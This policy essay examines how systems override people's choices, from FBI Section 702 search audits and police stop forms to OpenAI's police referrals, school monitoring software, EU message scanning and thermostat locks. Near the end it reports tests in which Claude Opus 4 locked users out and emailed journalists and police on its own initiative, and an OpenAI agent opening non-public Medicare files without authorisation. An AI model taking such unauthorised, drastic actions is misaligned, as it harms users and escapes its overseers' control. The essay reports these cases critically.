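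The division concluded that each use of this filter was legally a search. The software had not recorded these searches, so nobody could establish how many there had been or whom they concerned. Any that involved Americans had probably also gone ahead without the required approval and written reason. Because the log was incomplete, the 2024 figure of 5,518 search terms leaves out an unknown number, as does the compliance rate.

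The government responds that most of these searches were probably justified, since each one narrowed an earlier search that itself had to meet the standard. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a good reason to read the cousin's messages is not always a good reason to single out Ruth's. The division had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025 and allowed it back after the software was changed to log each use and ask for the usual approval. A similar tool was reported in 2026. If that report is right, fixing the filter did not settle whether the FBI's systems contain other tools like it.

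The division's lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's search system. They have found such problems by watching staff use it during office visits and training sessions. Auditors who only read logs would have been unlikely to find the filter, so it is worthwhile to have someone occasionally watch users work.

Wrong labels create a smaller gap. An analyst must mark whether a search term relates to an American, and a term marked as foreign is exempt from both the approval rule and the full audit. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches, over 90 per cent of which were searches for Americans marked as foreign. In samples from the year after RISAA, only 66 of about 11,000 searches marked as foreign, or 0.6 per cent, concerned Americans. One employee with outdated guidance made 37 of these errors. But if the FBI made 100,000 foreign searches in a year, the same error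 rate would mean 600 unapproved searches for Americans, several times the 127 violations in the full audit.

### Searches that nobody ran

Several FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff now avoid searches they ought to make. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about "audit fatigue", in which staff grow tired of answering questions about past searches. Both the National Security Division and the FBI's own audit office check every search for an American, so an analyst may have to explain the same search twice. The analyst has already had to write a justification and complete a long approval form. Many searches find nothing, which makes the effort seem even less worthwhile.

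Staff also fear punishment, and some call the consequences "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Of more than 800 cases that the FBI decided between June 2023 and November 2024, it found negligence in only six, and it referred one employee for suspected deliberate or reckless misuse. But some employees waited months for a decision, which is unpleasant even for someone who is eventually cleared. As with Karl in the hospital, deterrence depends on the penalty that people expect.

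The evidence for this concern is weak. None of the employees whom the Inspector General's staff interviewed admitted to avoiding searches, although several said that colleagues did. Employees might not want to admit to neglecting a possible threat, so their answers are not conclusive. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied why the number of searches fell. At one field office, lawyers have approved every Section 702 search since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Witnesses there said that the work was manageable and that analysts liked having a record to protect them. This is consistent with what Eargle and colleagues expected, that a chance to give reasons can make people more willing to act.

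Justice Department officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff were reading through Section 702 material by hand instead of searching it. If so, part of the fall in searches may not be a gain for privacy. An analyst who reads a hundred emails to find three from one person sees more private material than one who searches for that person's name, but the reading is not counted as a search.

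The department could check whether the FBI is failing to make needed searches by taking a random sample of investigations and asking experienced lawyers which searches the facts would have justified, without telling them which ones the FBI had made. That would be expensive, but it would test the concern directly. The yearly totals can't show whether needed searches were lost, because a drop of 90 per cent could consist entirely of useless searches or could include an important one.

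### The case for a warrant

Many civil liberties groups and members of Congress from both parties want the FBI to get a court's permission before it reads an American's messages in this collection. The reforms all leave that decision with the executive branch. The audits show that staff now mostly follow the FBI's standard, but a search can meet that standard without the probable cause a judge would normally require for a warrant. A compliance rate of 99 per cent therefore does not address the objection that the standard is too low. Critics can also point to the searches for donors and protesters, which went ahead even though the rules already required a justification.

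The government replies that a search collects nothing new and only helps an analyst find material the agencies already lawfully hold. The appeals courts that have considered the matter agree that agencies don't need a warrant to collect an American's messages incidentally while targeting a foreigner. Searching those messages afterwards is a separate question, and in *Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant for such searches, though she did not suppress the evidence.

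A warrant could also be impossible to get at the stage when a search is most useful. An analyst with an early tip may not yet have probable cause, and there is no reason to suspect the victim of a foreign cyberattack of wrongdoing. ODNI counted 786 search terms in 2025 that the FBI used mainly to protect the person concerned. But it would be simpler to ask these people for consent. The warrant amendment that the House rejected on a tied vote in April 2024 had exceptions for consent and emergencies.

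Requiring a judge's approval is more practical now that there are fewer searches. Judges could not have reviewed three million searches, but they could conceivably review 7,413 terms, particularly if one application could cover several. This would still add a lot to the surveillance court's work, since the court issued only 278 orders in 2025 for the national security surveillance and physical searches that already require probable cause. A sensible compromise might be to start with the sensitive categories. The FBI made 839 searches in those categories in 2025, up from 227 the year before, and it has not studied why the number rose.

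RISAA renewed Section 702 for only two years, until April 2026. The duty to audit every search was due to end on 20 April 2026, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own system for auditing them all. After that date, the full audit continues only if Congress passes another law requiring it or the Justice Department chooses to continue it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep checking every search whether or not the law requires it.

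### A fuller reason for stopping someone

The FBI's figures show how often staff searched and whether they followed the rules, but not how often a search found anything useful. Research on police street stops in New York includes such a measure. Officers there may stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk the person if they suspect a weapon. The person hasn't consented and isn't free to leave, though no software is involved in the decision.

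For years, officers recorded each stop on a form made up mostly of checkboxes. In March 2013 the department ordered them to describe the reasons for a stop in their own words as well. This resembles the FBI's change from a menu to a text box, except that officers also had to give their supervisors a copy.

Jonathan Mummolo studied the effect in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018). He used the department's records of millions of stops to compare the trends before and after the order, a design called an interrupted time series. A slow trend such as falling crime is unlikely to cause an abrupt change in behaviour on the date of a new rule. Mummolo also interviewed officers.

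Recorded stops fell sharply, and the share that produced evidence of the suspected crime, such as a weapon when the officer suspected one, rose immediately. Officers told Mummolo that they became more cautious because they took the order as a sign that their superiors were watching more closely. They seem to have cut back more on weakly justified stops, since cutting back at random would have left the share that produced evidence unchanged.

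The study had no control group of officers still under the old rule, so another event at the same time could have caused some of the change. A major trial over the constitutionality of the stops began less than two weeks after the order. Stops had also been falling since 2012, and over the longer period the police faced other pressures, including the court's ruling against the city in August 2013. The sudden change in the success rate is therefore better evidence of the order's effect than the fall in yearly stops, from more than 500,000 in 2012 to about 190,000 in 2013.

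Officers may also have stopped some people without recording it. If they left out mainly the stops that found nothing, the recorded success rate would rise even if they treated people the same as before. The records alone can't rule this out.

Finally, a higher success rate can accompany fewer discoveries. Suppose officers find 30 weapons in 1,000 stops before a reform and 20 weapons in 400 stops after it. The success rate rises from 3 to 5 per cent and officers make 590 fewer fruitless stops, but they also find ten fewer weapons. Whether the reform is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of needless stops and missed weapons. The FBI could at least make its own trade-off clearer by publishing how many of its searches produced useful intelligence before and after each reform.

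## Automated systems that already act against users' choices

New York's police recorded what each street stop found, but organisations whose software acts against users' choices seldom publish anything comparable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has released one quarterly total of its reports to police, but not how many of the people reported were dangerous. School districts, message providers, social media platforms and an electricity company have released other partial information. In most of these cases, the software flags a person and a staff member decides what to do, but some systems remove posts or lock devices automatically.

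### How OpenAI decides whom to tell

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can lead to a police report. Automated systems scan users' messages and behavior. When these systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it together with the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. If the conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

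This resembles the procedure at Marta's company, but OpenAI's description does not mention a written justification, a second person's approval or a later audit by someone who took no part in the decision. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral. They may not know about a referral, since Cheon and colleagues found no promise to tell them.

OpenAI's published rule on police referrals has become firmer. Under *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), reviewers who found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others "may refer" the case, so referral was optional. By April 2026, the company stated that it notifies the police in such cases.

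In August 2025 OpenAI was not telling the police about users who might harm themselves, because it considered their conversations uniquely private. It has since built ways to alert people close to such users. When the software detects possible self-harm by a teenager, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. The Star noted in *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) that OpenAI had not specified who these reviewers were. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

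OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer as their contact. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT first tells users that it may notify their contact and encourages them to get in touch themselves. A person reviews every notice before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour.

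| Who is told | Concern | Can the user prevent it? | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Imminent harm to others | OpenAI describes no way to opt out | OpenAI has not published a fixed list |
| Parent | Acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The parent can turn alerts off | A warning without details of the conversation |
| Trusted contact | Serious risk of self-harm by an adult | Yes, by naming nobody or removing the contact | The general reason, without a transcript |

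Unlike a notice to a trusted contact, an alert to a parent can override consent if the teenager objects, though parents have a claim to be informed and the police do not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI extended these alerts to teenagers whose accounts it deactivates for breaking its rules on violence. This shifts the purpose of parental alerts from protecting the teenager towards protecting other people, which is also the purpose of a police referral. Telling a parent is usually milder than telling the police, but not when the teenager is afraid of that parent.

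### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the software flagged the account about eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

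OpenAI said the activity did not appear to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also gives the company's reasons for not reporting people too readily: officers arriving unannounced at somebody's home can be distressing, and reports raise privacy concerns. A police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

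The case was escalated when the software flagged the messages, staff read them, and managers made the decision. But the managers had no more information than the staff. They could not see the user's home or her history with the police, and they were applying a rule that required signs of imminent planning. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the managers may have applied the rule correctly and the rule may have been wrong. An auditor who only checked decisions against the rule would have found no error.

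Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026) explains that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

That statement is hard to test. OpenAI made it knowing what the user had gone on to do, which makes the same messages look more alarming. A better test would give the messages to reviewers who had not heard of the case, mixed with messages from users who harmed nobody. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier, so it probably began before the shooting. Looser criteria help with new flags, but somebody has to review the old ones again, and she mentions no search through accounts that OpenAI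 had already banned.

The ban was a poor substitute for a referral to the police, because Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after the police released her name. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds at which the software flags a conversation.

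It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police had already removed guns from the home and later returned them, and knew about the shooter's mental health problems. A report from OpenAI might have led them to take the guns away again, or might just as easily have led only to another visit and another entry in a file. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision a missed opportunity, while the lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. Both can be right, since one bad outcome does not show how many harmless people a lower threshold would expose. But a missed attack draws far more blame than a needless report, so the scandal probably pushes companies towards reporting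 more people, as the threshold model predicts.

Outsiders still can't judge the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company would not hand over the conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A court may eventually see them. For now, the public has the company's summary of its reasoning and an apology from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

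### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not provide a breakdown by country or type of threat, the number of arrests, or a figure for any earlier quarter. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total whether the looser criteria increased referrals.

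ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in three months come to about one per million users, or fewer. This low rate doesn't show that the referrals were justified, because emergencies are rare too, and the rate would be the same if most of the 200 people had been writing fiction.

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and cites two news reports as support. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

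Based on those dates, his detention began about 20 June. If the referral led to the arrest, OpenAI made it before the third quarter began, so its main example is probably not among the 200. The referral may still have been a good one, and a child's life may have depended on it, but it does not help establish how the third-quarter referrals turned out. Two cases that the company picked itself would be weak evidence about 200 others anyway.

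The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI sent only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This complicates the principle that a company should disclose no more than the threatening passage. If a chatbot had proposed a violent scene and the user had played along, the user's messages alone would mislead the police. A limited referral should include whatever replies are needed to understand the threat, even though that makes it longer.

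OpenAI publishes more about requests from the authorities than about its own referrals to the police. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The 2025 figures do not show whether OpenAI doubted the other nine emergencies or had no data to give. For its own referrals, the company could similarly publish how many cases reached the deeper investigation and how many it sent to the police. Those figures would show what share of cases the investigation screens out, which would be 20% if 250 cases led to 200 referrals and 99% if 20,000 cases did.

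Outcomes would be more informative still, but they need a comparison group. Suppose police found serious preparations in 40 of the 200 cases. Some of those 40 people would have given up anyway, and relatives would have reported others. To estimate what the referrals added, a researcher would want to follow similar users whose cases fell just short of the threshold. OpenAI evidently keeps records of such decisions, because in February 2026 it could reconstruct a decision from June 2025. But asking the police what became of those users would reveal their names, which is the harm that not referring them had avoided.

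Missed cases are easier to count if investigators start from the attacks. After every serious attack, they could ask the large chatbot companies whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and what staff decided. Over several years this would produce a list of misses that did not depend on leaks to journalists. The list would not show how many innocent people the companies had reported, so the police would also have to tell the companies which referrals came to nothing.

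OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* says the first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has said that the report will include anonymised examples and relevant data, but it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or false alarms. Examples can help readers understand how reviewers think, but not how often they are wrong, particularly when the company chooses the examples.

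### When the chatbot itself might report someone

At OpenAI, staff decide whether to contact the police, but a chatbot that can send email could in principle do so itself. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described tests in which testers gave Claude Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, control of a computer and an instruction to take initiative. The model often responded drastically, for example by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. The situations were artificial, so the tests don't show how often this would happen to a real customer.

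Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, asks Claude to treat unauthorised reports to outsiders as essentially ruled out for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle once other options have run out. But it thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has not set up ways of handling such reports. Claude may still object or decline to help.

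This seems the right policy for now. A model that sees only the documents in front of it can't easily tell real fraud from an invented test, a misunderstanding or evidence somebody planted to provoke a report. An employee with the same suspicion can wait a week and ask a colleague. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will stay silent in some cases where a decent person would have spoken up.

The guidance covers what Claude does on its own initiative. It does not prevent Anthropic's staff from reporting a user, so it could coexist with a referral route like OpenAI's. Anthropic trains Claude to follow the guidance, but training can fail, so a business that wanted to be sure would withhold email access or require a person to approve each message. It would also need to log the messages Claude tried to send, because blocked attempts are the best warning that the guidance isn't working.

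### Monitoring in schools

Many American schools use software, from companies such as Gaggle, that scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or drugs. Gaggle's staff review flagged material and alert the school if they think it is serious. School officials then decide whether to speak to the student, call the parents or involve the police. Students may know about the monitoring, but those who need a school account for homework have little opportunity to refuse it.

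The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had raised about 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework. Human reviewers at the company had already passed these alerts, so the software's own rate of false flags was presumably higher. Officials may also have dismissed some real problems, but this can't be checked because their judgement is the only standard in the data.

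One of the Lawrence cases shows how an automatic action can damage the evidence needed to review it. The software flagged photography students' work as nudity and removed the pictures from their accounts. Officials then called the students in to explain pictures the officials could no longer see. Some students had copies elsewhere and could show that the people in the pictures were clothed. A student without a copy would have had no way to show this. The system should have hidden the pictures and kept them until a person decided whether to remove them, much as the phone lock expires unless a person confirms it.

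In Tennessee, monitoring software picked up an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl had made in a chat with friends. The police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have treated the joke as a chance to teach her something. The software worked as designed, but adults then failed her by passing the case on when they could have asked her what she meant.

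In Polk County, Florida, officials received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law on people who may be a danger to themselves or others. The total does not show how many of the children were in grave danger, so it cannot be read as a count of lives saved or of errors. A child whom officers take to hospital against her will may be less willing to tell anyone the next time she feels desperate.

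In 2023, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined this kind of monitoring for suicide risk. School staff told them that alerts had helped to identify at-risk students whom nobody had noticed. The researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it reduced harm. The staff's accounts deserve some weight because they knew the children. But they would naturally remember an alert that led them to a student in crisis, and would not know that the software had missed a student unless something terrible followed.

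A district could gather better evidence on monitoring software without running a formal experiment on children in danger. Schools usually introduce the software at different times, so researchers could compare suicide attempts and hospital visits before and after each start date with those in schools still waiting for it. They would need a great many schools because suicide is rare. They should also ask students whether they had stopped writing about their problems, since a fall in alerts could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement in students' health.

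### Scanning private messages for abuse images

Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than threats of violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they become aware of, so OpenAI has far less discretion over these reports than over reports of threats.

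Part of the software's task is also easier. It can detect images that investigators already know by comparing a file's code with a list. New images require a judgement, so false alarms are again a problem. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a tool that gives each image a risk score to help reviewers decide what to look at first. In OpenAI's internal tests, it cut the number of images for review by 48 per cent while finding about as many abusive ones, and the images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among roughly half as many flagged images doubles their share. Neither figure measures how many abusive images the old and new systems both missed.

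In the EU, scanning private messages conflicts with the law on the confidentiality of communications. A temporary 2021 regulation made an exception that let email and messaging providers keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse material and for adults soliciting children. A person must confirm any new image or suspected solicitation before the provider reports it to the authorities. If the provider removes a user's content or blocks their account, it must tell them how to seek redress.

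Providers that rely on the exception must report every year on the amount of data they processed, the cases they identified, users' complaints and the number and rate of errors. No chatbot company has accepted as full a reporting duty for referrals to the police. The providers' data were meant to show whether the exception was proportionate, meaning that the benefit to children justified the intrusion on everybody else, but the European Commission concluded in December 2023 that the available data were insufficient for a definitive judgement. Providers had counted different things, and national authorities often could not connect reports with investigations or convictions.

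The Commission added that it saw no indication that the exception was disproportionate, but this is weak reassurance because the figures that would have provided such an indication, such as error rates, were missing. If a provider learns of mistakes only through successful appeals, and 50 of 1,000 wrongly blocked users appeal and win, it will report 50 errors. Even innocent people have strong reasons not to appeal when they are accused of possessing abuse images. Rechecking a random sample of blocked accounts would find more of the errors, though reviewers would have to look at distressing and private material.

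Scanning is also so widespread that it would be hard to find a similar population whose messages nobody scanned, and a country with more convictions may just have more police working on such cases. Still, without any new technology, providers could use the same definitions of a case and an error, and police could return an outcome for a random sample of reports.

In 2024 the EU extended the temporary exception to 3 April 2026. Scanning after that date needs another legal basis, either a further extension or the permanent law that EU institutions have been debating since 2022. The expiry date requires legislators to review the evidence again, but it has not led to better evidence.

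### A reason for every removed post

Social media platforms remove posts, reduce their visibility and suspend accounts, often with no person involved. These actions override the user's choice to publish, usually under terms she accepted when she joined. Because the harm is generally smaller than that of a police visit and the platform can restore a post in seconds, it is reasonable to let software act first.

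Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, how she can challenge the restriction, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Larger platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. If the user complains, the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint.

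Of all the systems described here, this database comes closest to a public log of individual actions. It also shows how little a log can reveal when it is very large. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms used the fields differently and that much of the data was inconsistent. The data from X, formerly Twitter, was the most inconsistent. Some of the problems arose because the form did not suit everything the platforms had to report.

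Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 156 million statements from two months and found that TikTok had recorded over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The two services carry different content, have different rules and may count a decision differently, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of how their users behaved or how carefully each platform treated users' rights. The share of automated decisions also needs careful reading, because each platform labels its own decisions as automated or not, and an apparent rise in automation may be a change in labelling.

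The statements also omit the posts, which protects users' privacy. A researcher can read that software removed a video for hate speech but can't watch the video to check whether it contained any. Researchers can therefore use the database to find missing reasons, suspicious repetition and sudden changes in volume, but not to measure the proportion of correct decisions. Vetted researchers could estimate that proportion from a small random sample of the underlying posts, and they would learn more from 1,000 posts with their context than from another 100 million rows.

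Chatbots are beginning to impose similar restrictions. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after this happens several times. If a user makes requests that sexualise children, ChatGPT will remove the conversation and suspend access for 24 hours. A short pause is sensible to automate because it expires by itself. But removing a conversation could permanently delete a user's work, such as a novel, so the company should keep a copy for the appeal.

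### Thermostats that stopped responding

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 customers of Xcel Energy, an electricity company in Colorado, could not turn up their air conditioning. They had joined a programme that paid them $100 at the start and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. They could normally reverse the adjustment, but that afternoon, with temperatures above 30 degrees and an unexpected fault reducing the supply, Xcel declared an energy emergency and customers lost that option. Some told the local television station Denver7 that their homes had become uncomfortably hot.

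Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary and that this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override the change. The customers had agreed to the terms, but they refused the adjustment that afternoon, so the lock counts as an override of consent. It had a much better justification than most overrides, because a wider power cut would have switched off everyone's air conditioning.

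Here the software applied the decision to thousands of homes at once. Xcel's staff could decide whether there was a grid emergency, but could not consider whether a particular customer was 85 and ill. Prior approval for each household would have been impossible. Xcel would have done more by asking beforehand which customers needed cooling for medical reasons and exempting them from the lock, or by allowing a limited rise in power for anyone who pressed an emergency button.

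Xcel's figure of one thermostat lock in six years suggests restraint. The claim is unusually easy to check, because 22,000 households notice when their thermostats stop working, and newspapers would soon report an unlogged override of this kind. But the count doesn't show how many people were affected or how seriously. Xcel's one event affected 22,000 households, while 200 police referrals in three months affected perhaps a few hundred people, far more seriously. The figure also doesn't establish that the lock was necessary. To determine that, engineers would have to compare the electricity it saved with the shortage on the grid, and estimate how many customers would have kept the adjustment if the company had asked them to.

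### Twelve weeks before anyone told the government

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September. This was unauthorised access, unlike an override that a hospital or a chatbot company permits in an emergency. No rule allowed the agent to open the files in exceptional circumstances, and nobody with authority over them had approved it.

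The incident is still relevant to the design of safeguards, because after-the-fact approval and review both depend on prompt notice. Even a strict deadline might not have prevented all of the 84-day delay, since such deadlines usually run from when an organisation learns of the event, and OpenAI may not have noticed the access at once. It would therefore be useful for companies to publish, for every incident, when their logs first recorded the access and when a person first understood the log entry. A long gap between those two dates would call for better monitoring, while a legal deadline would address a long delay between the second date and the notice.
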